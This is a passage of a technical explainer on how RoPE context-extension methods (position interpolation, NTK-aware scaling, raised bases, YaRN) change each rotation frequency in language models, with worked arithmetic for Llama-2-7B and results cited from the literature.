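# How extending the context window of RoPE language models changes their positional mechanisms

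## What is rotary position embedding, and why does it fail beyond the trained length?

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), introduced in 2021, is the method most current language models use to keep track of word order. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which compare tokens using a calculation that ignores their positions, so they need another way to represent order. RoPE provides this by rotating the vectors that the model compares, through angles that grow with each token's position. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama, GPT and DeepSeek among the model families that use it.

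The formula works for a token at any position, but models that use it break down soon after a text exceeds the longest one in their training. Engineers enable these models to handle longer texts by slowing some or all of the rotations, often with a little further training. However, the parts of the model that rely on the rotations learned to use them at their original speeds. How the slowing affects those parts depends on what the rotations contribute to a single comparison between two tokens.

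### From attention scores to rotations

That comparison happens in an attention head, and each layer of a transformer has several heads working in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then computes a score for each earlier token and for the current token itself, by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key and dividing by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in each query and key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Because of the exponential, a key that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and a key that scores 10 higher gets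 about 22,000 times its weight, so one score far above the rest can take almost all of a head's attention.

Position plays no part in this arithmetic, except that a token cannot attend to later ones. Attention in this bare form goes by the name NoPE, for "no position encoding". RoPE adds one step, between the making of the queries and keys and the dot product. It splits the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. In a token at position m, the arrow of pair i turns by the angle mω_i, where

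ω_i = b^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1.

The constant b is the base. Pair 0 turns one radian (about 57 degrees) per token whatever the base, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before it by the same ratio. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, the rotation does not change the vector's length, so position affects the score only through angles.

Take one pair on its own. Suppose that in the query, at position m, its arrow has length u and points at angle α, while in the key, at position n, it has length v and points at angle β. Without RoPE the pair adds uv cos(α − β) to the dot product. With RoPE the query's arrow has turned by mω_i and the key's by nω_i, and the pair adds uv cos(α − β + (m − n)ω_i). Turning both arrows by the same amount would leave the angle between them alone, so only the difference m − n survives. This is the distance Δ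 between the two tokens. Write A_i for uv/√d and φ_i for α − β, add up the pairs, and the whole score becomes

S(Δ) = Σ A_i cos(ω_i Δ + φ_i).

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same quantity with a cosine and a sine term for each pair of dimensions. The form with φ_i makes it easier to separate the effects of content and distance. The content of the two tokens determines the amplitudes A_i and the offsets φ_i, while the distance Δ between them determines the phase ω_i Δ, which is how far each pair of dimensions has turned. Context extension changes the frequencies ω_i, which are constants that the designer picks before training.

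RoPE does not always make scores fade as tokens grow further apart, although this was an early argument for using it. If φ_i equals −ω_i r in every pair, all the cosines reach 1 together at distance r, and the score peaks there, whether r is 1 or 1,000. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any distance, some key puts the largest weight at exactly that distance. It also shows that for random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. Scores do fade when the query and key start out aligned, for example when all their coordinates are identical.

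Trained heads form different attention patterns. A position head attends to a fixed offset, such as the previous token, whatever the words are. A content head, which many authors call a semantic head, attends according to what the tokens are. A retrieval head is a content head that copies needed information from far back in the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, detect retrieval heads by checking how often the token a head weights most is also the token the model writes next.

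### Notation and a worked model

Published formulas use θ for the base, the frequencies, or both. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) uses b for the base and θ for the frequencies. Barbero and colleagues use θ for the base, which they call the "base wavelength", and g for the frequencies. Wertheimer and colleagues use θ for both, while *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the base with a capital Θ. The common term "base frequency" is confusing because it also refers to b, and a higher b makes every pair after the first turn more slowly. From here on, b is the base and ω_i is a frequency.

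Conventions also differ on which coordinates form a pair. Most formulas pair neighbours, coordinates 2i and 2i + 1. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some implementations instead split the vector into two halves and pair each coordinate with its counterpart in the other half. Reordering the coordinates makes the two arrangements equivalent, but "the last 36 dimensions" is a set of 18 slow pairs only under the first. Counting pairs instead of dimensions avoids this ambiguity.

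Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is the worked example throughout. Each of its heads has d = 128 coordinates, which form 64 pairs numbered 0 to 63. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the model's base as 10,000 and its trained length L, the longest text in its original training, as 4,096 tokens. With these values ω_i is 10^(−i/16), so each pair turns ten times more slowly than the pair sixteen places before it.

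The wavelength λ_i = 2π/ω_i is the number of tokens over which pair i makes one full turn, so the pair completes L/λ_i turns within the trained length L.

| Pair | Frequency (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 112 | 37 |
| 33 | 0.0087 | 726 | 5.6 |
| 45 | 0.00154 | 4,080 | 1.004 |
| 46 | 0.00133 | 4,712 | 0.87 |
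| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,410 | 0.075 |

Pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one full turn within 4,096 tokens, though pair 45 barely does, and pairs 46 to 63 do not. The slowest, pair 63, turns only about 27 degrees over the longest text used in training. Below, "fast" refers to the first group and "slow" to the second, although rotation speed falls gradually from pair to pair, with no sudden drop between 45 and 46.

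Newer models use a wider range of rotation speeds. With a base of 500,000, the value in Llama 3, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 turns over a window of 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026, *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*).

### What happens past the trained length

Studies of how models handle long texts often use two measurements, perplexity and the needle test. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 7 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The needle test, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) credits to Kamradt in 2023, plants one fact in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to report it. Perplexity averages over every token, most of which can be predicted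 from nearby words, while the needle test depends on a single distant passage.

Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of the first Llama 7B model, which has the same heads as Llama-2-7B but a trained length of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, a level they compare to that of an untrained model.

Past its trained length of 2,048 tokens, the model fails to use even nearby evidence, which is a broader failure than expected. If the question is at position 3,000 and the evidence is at position 2,900, the model cannot answer, although distances of 100 tokens were common in its training. The softmax may explain this. The query at position 3,000 is compared with the key at 2,900, but also with hundreds of keys more than 2,048 tokens back. If any of those keys gets an inflated score, it takes attention weight away from the evidence.

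No cosine exceeds 1, so S(Δ) can never be larger than the sum of the amplitudes A_i. That sum can be very large if the pairs cancel one another over the distances that training covers, and the score can then become inflated at longer distances, where they may no longer cancel. Chen and colleagues showed this effect by fitting a cosine sum with 64 pairs to random points between distances 0 and 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but went beyond 8,000 outside it. With a penalty on large coefficients, the fit stayed about as small outside the range as inside. The exercise proves that a cosine sum can stay small up to L and become very large beyond it. It used no data from trained heads, so measurements are needed to find out whether they have such amplitudes.

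The usual explanation of the breakdown, the out-of-range account, is that beyond the trained length L the slow pairs reach phases that never occurred in training, and the head's response to them is arbitrary. Most papers call such phases "out of distribution". Suppose a query and key whose arrows in pair 63 start out aligned. Over the 4,096 tokens of Llama-2-7B's training, the cosine of that pair falls only from 1 to 0.89, so training adjusted the head's matrices to a quantity that hardly changes. At a distance of 8,192 the cosine is 0.59. Past about 13,600 it is negative, and at 32,768 it is −0.80, so a pair that always raised the score in training now lowers it. A fast pair does not reach new phases in this way. By distance 5,000 pair 20 has made nearly 45 turns, and its phase is very close to thousands that occurred in training.

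Peng and colleagues suggest why models might come to depend on these pairs. A pair that never completes a turn has a different phase at every distance, so the network can use it to determine a token's distance from the start of the text. Fast pairs repeat, so their phase alone does not distinguish distance 10 from distance 10 plus one wavelength.

*LeRoPE* (2026) gives an example from models that learn their own frequencies in training. The band of dimension pairs that dominated the attention score in these models settled at a wavelength of about 2.2 times the trained length. Its contribution was negative or close to zero at every distance in the training window, then turned positive just beyond it. When positions were left unchanged, these models degraded more sharply on long texts than models with standard RoPE.

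### The critical dimension

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, gave the account its standard formula. A pair completes a turn in training if λ_i ≤ L, which is the same as i ≤ (d/2) log_b(L/2π). Counting coordinates, two to a pair, gives what they call the critical dimension:

critical dimension = 2⌈(d/2) log_b(L/2π)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Llama-2-7B the logarithm is 0.7035 and the product with 64 is 45.03. Rounding up gives 46 pairs, or 92 dimensions out of 128. The other 36 dimensions are pairs 46 to 63. The original paper fixes b at 10,000. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, apply the formula to any base and find 70 dimensions for Llama-3-8B, with b = 500,000 and L = 8,192. That model has 29 slow pairs out of 64, against 18 in Llama-2-7B, even though its training texts were twice as long.

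Liu and colleagues then split the attention scores of Llama-2-7B into contributions from the first 92 dimensions and the last 36, and tracked both over texts of up to 100,000 tokens. In versions they had fine-tuned with larger bases, the contribution from the first 92 stayed fairly stable at all distances, while that from the last 36 fluctuated widely. Perplexity rose sharply at about the length where the last 36 dimensions reached phases not seen in training.

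Two interventions tested whether this correlation is causal. The first left the fast pairs unchanged but capped the position count of the last 36 dimensions at 4,096, so that later tokens did not rotate them any further. The swings in the scores shrank considerably in all heads but one, and the model handled long texts better. The second deleted the 36 dimensions and fine-tuned the trimmed model on ordinary 4,096-token texts. This model held up beyond 20,000 tokens, far better than the full model after the same fine-tuning. Together, the results are good evidence that the slow pairs cause the collapse. However, both tests use perplexity as the measure of success, so they don't show whether the trimmed model could still find a particular fact 15,000 tokens back.

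Lowering the base gave further support to this account. A smaller b speeds up every pair except pair 0. Within 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair completes a quarter turn at b = 2,608, enough for its cosine to first change sign, half a turn at b = 1,304, and a full turn at b = 652. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with a range of small bases and found that perplexity on long texts improved slightly from 10,000 down to 8,000, moderately down to 2,608, and faster at 1,304 and 652, as expected under this account.

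The critical dimension is a less reliable predictor of how much text a model can use. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) notes that the usable length also depends on the fine-tuning data, the behaviour of the attention heads, the task, and how many long-range dependencies the training texts contain.

### Where unseen phases are not enough

Men and colleagues tested the small-base remedy on retrieval as well as perplexity. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with b = 500, which shortens the longest wavelength to about 2,850 tokens, so the model sees every phase during training. Perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, but the model could not retrieve information from a text of 1,000 tokens, a quarter of its original trained length. They call this a superficial long-context capability. Familiar phases can therefore prevent a collapse without enabling a model to use distant text,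 and low perplexity is weak evidence of retrieval ability.

Wertheimer and colleagues agree that slow pairs leave their trained range, but argue that this alone doesn't explain what goes wrong inside a head. Their explanation involves the attention sink, a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a head's attention when no other token is relevant. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B, they found that a head's keys and queries form two tight clusters pointing in roughly opposite directions, so most scores are negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its score is close to zero and therefore higher than the others. Past the trained length, the extra rotation scatters the clusters until they overlap. Some ordinary keys then happen to align with the query and score above zero, which draws attention away from the sink. In Llama-3-8B, the sink's share of attention was steady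 up to 8,000 tokens and then fell towards zero. It stayed roughly constant when they left the rotation out of the calculation.

This fits the out-of-range account and adds a step it lacked. The same paper also reports results for small models trained from scratch on 4,096-token texts and scored on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that includes needle tests. A standard RoPE model with a billion parameters scored 39.72 at 4,096 tokens and 0.01 at twice that length. A model with its frequencies raised so that every pair completed a turn scored 16.04 at 4,096 tokens, 7.60 at twice that length and 2.37 at four times. Its score fell more gradually, but it did much worse than the standard model at the trained length, so the slow pairs that cause the breakdown evidently do something useful within the trained range.

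Some proposed causes do not depend on which phases training covered. Wu and colleagues argue that the fast pairs, taken together, behave like random noise as the distance varies, and that this noise can reverse which of two keys a query scores higher when only their positions change. In a longer window, more pairs rotate far enough to add to this noise.

Another cause is dilution, which both *Jet-Long* (2026) and *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) treat as a separate failure. The softmax divides by a sum over all keys, and a longer text has more of them. If a key scores 8 higher than 4,095 competitors with equal scores, it gets 42 per cent of the weight; with 32,767 such competitors, it gets 8 per cent. No choice of frequencies changes this sum. But dilution is gradual. Doubling the number of competitors can at most halve a key's weight, which is far too little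 to take perplexity from 7 to above 1,000 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The slow pairs remain the best-supported cause of such a sudden collapse.

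## What do position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and a raised base do to each frequency?

All three methods slow the rotations so that the slow pairs reach fewer phases unseen in training when the text is longer, but they differ in how much they slow each pair. When Llama-2-7B is extended from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, an extension factor s of 8, position interpolation slows every pair by a factor of 8. NTK-aware scaling and a raised base leave pair 0 unchanged and slow each later pair more than the one before it. At pair 63, the factor reaches 8 with NTK-aware scaling and 47 with a base of 500,000. The table gives the resulting wavelengths in tokens.

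| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | Base of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 112 | 894 | 216 | 379 |
| 33 | 726 | 5,805 | 2,156 | 5,454 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 37,694 | 21,507 | 78,400 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 435,281 | 435,281 | 2,559,000 |

### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues introduced position interpolation in June 2023. Just before releasing their paper, they learned that a developer writing as kaiokendev had described the same idea in a blog post and used it to extend a model's context window from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens.

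The method divides every token's position by s before the rotation. A token at position 32,768 then rotates as if it were at 4,096, and a token at position 5 as if it were at 0.625. This is the same as dividing every ω_i by s, so the formula for the score gives

S_new(Δ) = Σ A_i cos((ω_i/s)Δ + φ_i) = S_old(Δ/s).

For a given query and key, position interpolation stretches the curve of score against distance by a factor of s without changing its shape. With s = 8, the score at distance 32,768 equals the original score at 4,096, so no pair of dimensions rotates past the range it covered in training. The drawback is at short distances, where adjacent tokens now score as if they were an eighth of a token apart, and a peak at distance 1 moves to distance 8. Pair 0 now turns 7 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57. The scores match the stretched curve only if the query and key stay the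 same. Above the first layer, those vectors also change, because they depend on what the heads in lower layers attended to.

Training used only whole-number distances, so the model has no direct experience of a distance of 0.125 or 0.625. Chen and colleagues argue that scores there are safe because a sum of cosines is smooth. Between two neighbouring whole numbers it cannot stray far from the straight line that joins its values at those two points. In the notation used here, they bound the gap by

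d · max A_i / (32 ln b),

which comes to d · max A_i / 295 for a base of 10,000. For distances beyond the trained range, the bound in the original RoPE paper is at least 2d · max A_i, about 600 times larger. This ratio compares two ceilings that limit different things: the first limits the departure from a line between trained values, the second the whole score. The first is enough to rule out the explosive scores that direct extrapolation can produce. It leaves open whether a head still attends to the right token.

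Interpolation creates some new phases. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024) divided the circle into 360 one-degree intervals and counted how often the rotation angle of each dimension pair in Llama-2-7B falls in each interval over 4,096 tokens. They then doubled the window, either halving the frequency or leaving it unchanged. Halving the frequency kept pair 6 closer to its trained distribution, but pair 22 stayed closer with its frequency unchanged, because halving it filled many intervals that had been empty.

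The result for pair 22 comes from a numerical coincidence. Its wavelength is 148.998 tokens, almost a whole number, so over 4,096 tokens it points repeatedly in about the same 149 directions, 2.4 degrees apart. At half speed, every second token falls midway between two of them. The histogram counts these phases as wholly unseen, although each is only 1.2 degrees from a familiar one, which changes a cosine by about 0.02 at most. A slow pair moves much further from familiar phases when it runs past its trained range. The measure still has some practical value. At s = 4, the same researchers divided only the frequencies for which it favoured division, then fine-tuned the model. The model averaged 30.12 on LongBench-E, a set of 13 long-text tasks, against 28.87 with position interpolation.

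Without further training, a model still works after a modest extension of its context window but fails after a large one. Chen and colleagues extended the first Llama 7B from 2,048 tokens and measured perplexity on books, which was 16.10 for the version extended to 8,192 tokens and 112.13 for the one extended to 16,384. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, these fell to 7.12 and 7.05, slightly better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048. A version extended to 32,768 tokens and fine-tuned for 1,000 steps reached 6.77 over its full window and 7.23 over 2,048 tokens.

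They also hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler and asked the model to recall it. They counted a distance as usable if the model succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time at that distance and at every shorter one they tested. By this lenient standard, the interpolated models could use their whole new window, up to 32,768 tokens, after 200 training steps. In models trained on longer texts with unchanged frequencies, the usable distance grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens in 10,000 steps. Training on longer texts therefore does not produce the rapid gain unless the frequencies are also changed.

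### NTK-aware scaling

Fast pairs have already gone through every phase in training, so they do not need slowing, and slowing them makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. In 2023 a developer known as bloc97 proposed NTK-aware scaling to fix this, and Peng and colleagues later wrote it up. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to work on that theory, networks have trouble learning fine detail from a low-dimensional input, such as a single number for position, unless its encoding contains high frequencies.

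The theory supplies the motive, but the formula follows from two simple conditions. The fastest pair should keep its speed, and the slowest should slow exactly s times. Any base meets the first condition, since ω_0 is always 1. The second requires

b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d), so that b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2)).

For s = 8 and d = 128, the new base is about 82,700, and pair i slows by a factor of 8^(i/63). *MrRoPE* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the pairs to the digits of a number, with the fastest pair as the units digit. In these terms, NTK-aware scaling multiplies the base of every digit by the same factor, here 8^(1/63), an increase of about 3.4 per cent.

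Each pair's cosine stretches by its own factor, so the score curve no longer stretches uniformly. The effect on nearby tokens is small. At distance 1, every pair stays within 5 degrees of its old phase, whereas position interpolation shifts pair 0 by 50 degrees.

The NTK-aware formula doesn't keep all the slow pairs within their trained range at the far end of the window, because only pair 63 slows by the full factor of 8. Pair 46, the fastest of the slow pairs, slows by a factor of 4.6. It makes 1.52 turns by 32,768 tokens, compared with at most 0.87 in training, but returns to familiar phases after completing its first turn. Pair 50 reached 0.49 of a turn in training and now reaches 0.75, so all its phases are new beyond a distance of about 21,300 tokens.

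To keep pair 46 within its trained range, the base must satisfy (b′/b)^(46/64) = 8, so it must be about 180,000, more than twice the formula's value. The formula gives a base this large only when s is about 17, even though the intended extension is 8. Peng and colleagues, who call phases beyond the trained range "out-of-bound" values, also recommend setting s higher than the intended extension, and add that the best base usually has to be found by trial and error.

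The measurements on the first Llama 7B fit this arithmetic well. The model was trained on lengths of up to 2,048 tokens. Pair 41 is the fastest of its slow pairs, and the formula keeps that pair in range up to 2,048 · s^(41/63) tokens. The perplexities below were measured on mathematical texts without fine-tuning. The unmodified model's perplexity is 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| s | Intended length | Pair 41 in range up to | Perplexity at half the intended length | Perplexity at the intended length |
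|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 3,215 | 4.08 | 5.97 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 5,048 | 3.84 | above 10 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 7,926 | 4.24 | above 10 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 12,444 | 6.85 | above 10 |

In every row the model does worse at the length the formula was meant to reach. At s = 16 perplexity starts to climb sooner, rising from 5.22 at 8,192 tokens to 6.85 at 16,384, and the calculated limit lies between those two lengths. Position interpolation does better at s = 2, with a perplexity of 3.90 at 4,096 tokens. By s = 8 its perplexity is above 10 at every length, even at 2,048 tokens, where the perplexity with NTK-aware scaling is still 4.64.

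EleutherAI, a research group with a member who co-wrote YaRN, describes the comparison between position interpolation and NTK-aware scaling as mixed. Neither method was better at every length after 400 steps of fine-tuning at s = 16. NTK-aware scaling had the lower perplexity at 2,048 tokens (4.39 versus 5.70) and kept its lead up to 16,384. At the full 32,768 tokens, its perplexity rose to 8.49, while position interpolation's fell to 3.57. Even some training on full-length texts did not make up for a base that was too small.

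Another developer, emozilla, proposed dynamic scaling in 2023. It recomputes s as the text grows, setting it to the larger of 1 and l/L, where l is the current number of tokens and L is the trained length. A text within the trained length therefore keeps the original frequencies, and the model performs as well on it as before. The method works with any rule that takes an s, and is called "dynamic NTK" when that rule is NTK-aware scaling. When s changes, the rotation of every earlier token changes too, so software that caches keys has to store them before rotating them.

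Peng and colleagues write that dynamic NTK works exceptionally well without fine-tuning, but in their own results it did worse than position interpolation with the same dynamic rule. It scored 5.97 against 3.90 at 4,096 tokens, and above 10 against 6.18 at 8,192. This is probably because dynamic scaling always applies the NTK formula at its intended length, where the base it gives is too small.

### A raised base with further training

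Raising the base by hand is the same operation as NTK-aware scaling, and Peng and colleagues classify it that way. Raising it from 10,000 to 500,000 corresponds to s = 47 in the NTK-aware formula, and raising it to 1,000,000 corresponds to s = 93. In practice, developers who raise the base by hand choose a value well above what the formula gives for their target length, then continue training on long texts. Many papers call this "adjusted base frequency", or ABF.

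With a base of 500,000, pairs 1 to 34 slow less than they would under position interpolation at s = 8, and pairs 35 to 63 slow more. Pair 46 rotates 16.6 times slower, so it covers only 0.42 of a turn over 32,768 tokens, about half its trained range. Pair 63 turned 27 degrees over the original 4,096 tokens in training and now turns just over half a degree across the same distance. The slow pairs reach no new phases, but their angles change much less with distance than before.

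Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, raised the base of Llama 2 to 1,000,000 and fine-tuned on sequences of 16,384 tokens, for 10,000 steps by default. The resulting models remained stable on texts of up to 100,000 tokens, about six times the fine-tuning length. The lower frequencies may explain this stability. Pair 46, for example, rotates 27 times more slowly, so it stays within its original range of angles up to about 112,000 tokens and completes its first turn at 129,000. Peng and colleagues measured the 7B version's perplexity at 2.54 for 98,304 tokens and 2.71 for 131,072, so the model starts to get slightly worse around there.

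Liu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general limit. If a model has a raised base and fine-tunes only at its original length, they predict that it will work up to the new wavelength of the first pair past the critical dimension, which is pair 46 in Llama-2-7B. In their experiments with bases above 10,000, perplexity stayed steady up to a clear limit and then worsened quickly, and the turning points matched the prediction. The formula also runs backwards, to give the smallest base for a desired length L′:

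b_min = 10,000^(ln(L′/2π) / ln(L/2π)).

For 32,768 tokens this gives a base of about 192,000. This is slightly above the 180,000 that pair 46 requires because it is calculated from the exact point between pairs 45 and 46 where the wavelength equals the trained length.

Training at the full new length relaxes the requirement, since the model can then learn the phases it lacked. The best base then has to be found by experiment, and results differ. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) extended a Llama-3 model, whose base is 500,000, to 64,000 tokens. Keeping the original base hurt performance considerably, and 8 million worked better than the 4 million that the NTK-aware formula suggests. In a further extension to 512,000 tokens, bases of 128 and 256 million both beat the suggested 64 million. By the phase arithmetic, keeping every slow pair of Llama-3-8B within its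 trained range at s = 8 would take a base of about 22 million, so at 8 million some slow pairs still go beyond that range.

*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) found less need to go beyond the formula. It extended a model that reads images and text from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, starting from a base of 1 million. It compared bases of 2, 4 and 8 million and found that a moderate increase was enough. The two findings do not directly conflict, because this paper used an extension factor of 4 and a variant of RoPE adapted to visual input.

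Raising the base is now common. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists InternLM2, which increased its base from 50,000 to 1 million for a context of 32,000 tokens, and Phi-4, which uses a base of about 250,000 for 16,000. Qwen3 raises its base for training at 32,000 tokens, then reaches 128,000 by adding YaRN and changing how attention handles long texts.

### Does slower decay explain the benefit?

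Researchers usually raise the base because RoPE makes attention fade with distance and a higher base slows the fading. Rozière and colleagues write that the change reduces a bias towards short-distance attention. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the same reason in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* for raising Llama 2's base to 500,000. In their early experiments with the original base, the model could not attend effectively beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long texts.

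Queries and keys whose coordinates are all 1 illustrate the decay. Every coordinate pair is aligned at distance zero, and the score at distance Δ is proportional to Σ cos(ω_i Δ). With the original frequencies, after averaging out rapid oscillations, this sum falls to about 3 per cent of its starting value at 4,096 tokens and close to zero at 32,768. Position interpolation at s = 8 raises the value at 32,768 to about 3 per cent, because it gives each distance the score that the original frequencies give at one eighth of that distance. A base of 500,000 raises it to about 16 per cent. Both changes therefore reduce the decay in this special case, and the raised base reduces it more.

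Xiong and colleagues compared the methods by training four versions of Llama-2-7B on 80 billion further tokens in sequences of 32,768. Perplexity on books was 6.548 with the original frequencies, 6.341 with position interpolation and 6.323 with the raised base. Every version except the one with the original frequencies achieved perfect accuracy on the passkey test. On a harder test, in which the model had to return the first sentence of the text, only the version with plain RoPE and a raised base kept its performance up to the full 32,768 tokens.

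The ranking fits the decay account, but the fourth version is evidence against it. It used xPos, a relative of RoPE that smooths out the fast oscillations, with a similar correction for decay, and it still did not perform well over the full window in the first-sentence test, so slower decay was not sufficient. The premise that RoPE makes attention decay with distance is also weak. Barbero and colleagues found no average decay for random vectors, and Chen and colleagues point out that the theoretical bound behind the idea is too loose to guarantee decay. Xiong and colleagues plotted the decay for all-ones vectors but did not measure it in trained heads.

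They offer a second explanation based on granularity, the distance between the encodings of neighbouring positions. They measure it as roughly the average angle, in radians, by which a pair turns from one token to the next. For ordinary RoPE this is 1/ln b, which gives 0.109 at a base of 10,000 and 0.076 at 500,000. Position interpolation divides the original figure by s, leaving 0.027 at s = 4 and 0.014 at s = 8. Neighbouring positions are therefore much easier to tell apart with a raised base than with position interpolation, which accounts for the raised base's advantage. Granularity does not explain why the original frequencies fail, because they separate neighbouring positions the most.

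Counting the slow pairs, those that do not complete a turn over 32,768 tokens, gives the same ranking. There are only 4 with the original base, 18 with position interpolation (the same number as in the original training) and 22 with a base of 500,000. If heads need pairs that barely rotate to recognise distant content, this count could matter more than average decay, and it would explain why long training at the original base achieved so little. The four-way comparison cannot separate these explanations, because raising the base changes decay, granularity and the number of slow pairs together.

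### Why a smaller base can also help

In Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 10,000 was the worst of the bases tried for long texts, and both raising and lowering it improved perplexity. If long texts required slower decay, lowering the base should have made perplexity worse.

A higher base keeps the slow pairs within the range of angles covered in training until the text gets too long, whereas a low enough base makes them complete a full rotation during fine-tuning. At a base of 500, pair 63 turns 19 times faster than at the original base, and pair 46 almost 9 times faster. Perplexity then worsens gradually as the text gets longer, with no sharp limit, and the model remained usable beyond 48,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 16,000-token texts instead, a base of 500 extended the model's context to almost a million tokens.

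Retrieval does not benefit from smaller bases in the same way. Men and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with a base of 500 and also fine-tuned Baichuan2-7B on 32,000-token texts with a range of bases. Baichuan2-7B's perplexity stayed low at every base tested, but its accuracy on a harder retrieval test fell markedly once the base dropped below a certain value. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) agrees with them, describing the long-context ability gained from smaller bases as superficial.

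## How do YaRN and LongRoPE treat fast and slow frequencies differently?

NTK-aware scaling and a raised base change every speed through a single number, so a base high enough to keep the slow pairs within their trained range also slows many faster pairs unnecessarily. YaRN instead groups the pairs by how many turns each makes in training and applies a different rule to each group. LongRoPE finds a separate factor for every pair by trial. Both slow the fastest pairs little or not at all and the slowest by about s or more, so they differ mainly in how they treat the pairs in between and where they draw the boundary.

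### YaRN's rule for each group

Peng and colleagues start from r_i = L/λ_i, the number of turns that pair i makes within the trained length. A pair with more than 32 turns keeps its frequency. A pair with less than one turn has its frequency divided by s, as in position interpolation. Between these limits, the new frequency is a weighted average of the two:

ω_i′ = (1 − γ_i) ω_i/s + γ_i ω_i, where γ_i = (r_i − 1)/31.

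In Llama-2-7B, pairs 0 to 20 keep their original frequencies, pairs 46 to 63 slow by the full factor s, and pairs 21 to 45 slow by less than s. Pair 33 makes 5.6 turns, so γ is 0.15, and at s = 8 the pair slows by a factor of 3.9. The limits of 1 and 32 turns come from experiments on Llama models, and Peng and colleagues advise tuning them for other model families. The table adds YaRN to the earlier comparison of wavelengths, in tokens, for an extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

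| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | Base of 500,000 | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 112 | 894 | 216 | 379 | 112 |
| 33 | 726 | 5,805 | 2,156 | 5,454 | 2,833 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 37,694 | 21,507 | 78,400 | 37,694 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 435,281 | 435,281 | 2,559,000 | 435,281 |

With YaRN, every slow pair turns exactly as far by the end of the new window as it did by the end of the original window in training. Pair 50 reaches 0.49 of a turn, whereas NTK-aware scaling takes it to 0.75.

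Each pair's phase occurred in training, but the combination of phases did not. At a distance of 800 tokens, pairs 0 to 20 have the phases they had at 800 in training, while pairs 46 to 63 have the phases they had at 100. Position interpolation avoids this mismatch because it moves all pairs to the same shorter distance. The mismatch would not affect a head that relies only on fast pairs or only on slow pairs, but it might affect a head that combines them.

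### The temperature

YaRN also divides each attention score by a temperature t before the softmax, where √(1/t) = 0.1 ln s + 1. This multiplies every score by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.46 at s = 8 and 1.81 at s = 32. The multiplication widens the gaps between scores, which concentrates the attention weights on fewer keys. Implementations multiply the rotated queries and keys by √(1/t) each, which adds no computation.

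The change counteracts dilution. In the earlier example, the share of a key with a lead of 8 fell from 42 to 8 per cent as the text grew to 32,768 tokens. Multiplying the scores by 1.46 raises the lead to 11.7 and the share to 78 per cent, well above the original 42. A key with a lead of less than about 4.5 still has a smaller share than it had in the shorter text. The temperature increases mistaken leads by the same factor as correct ones.

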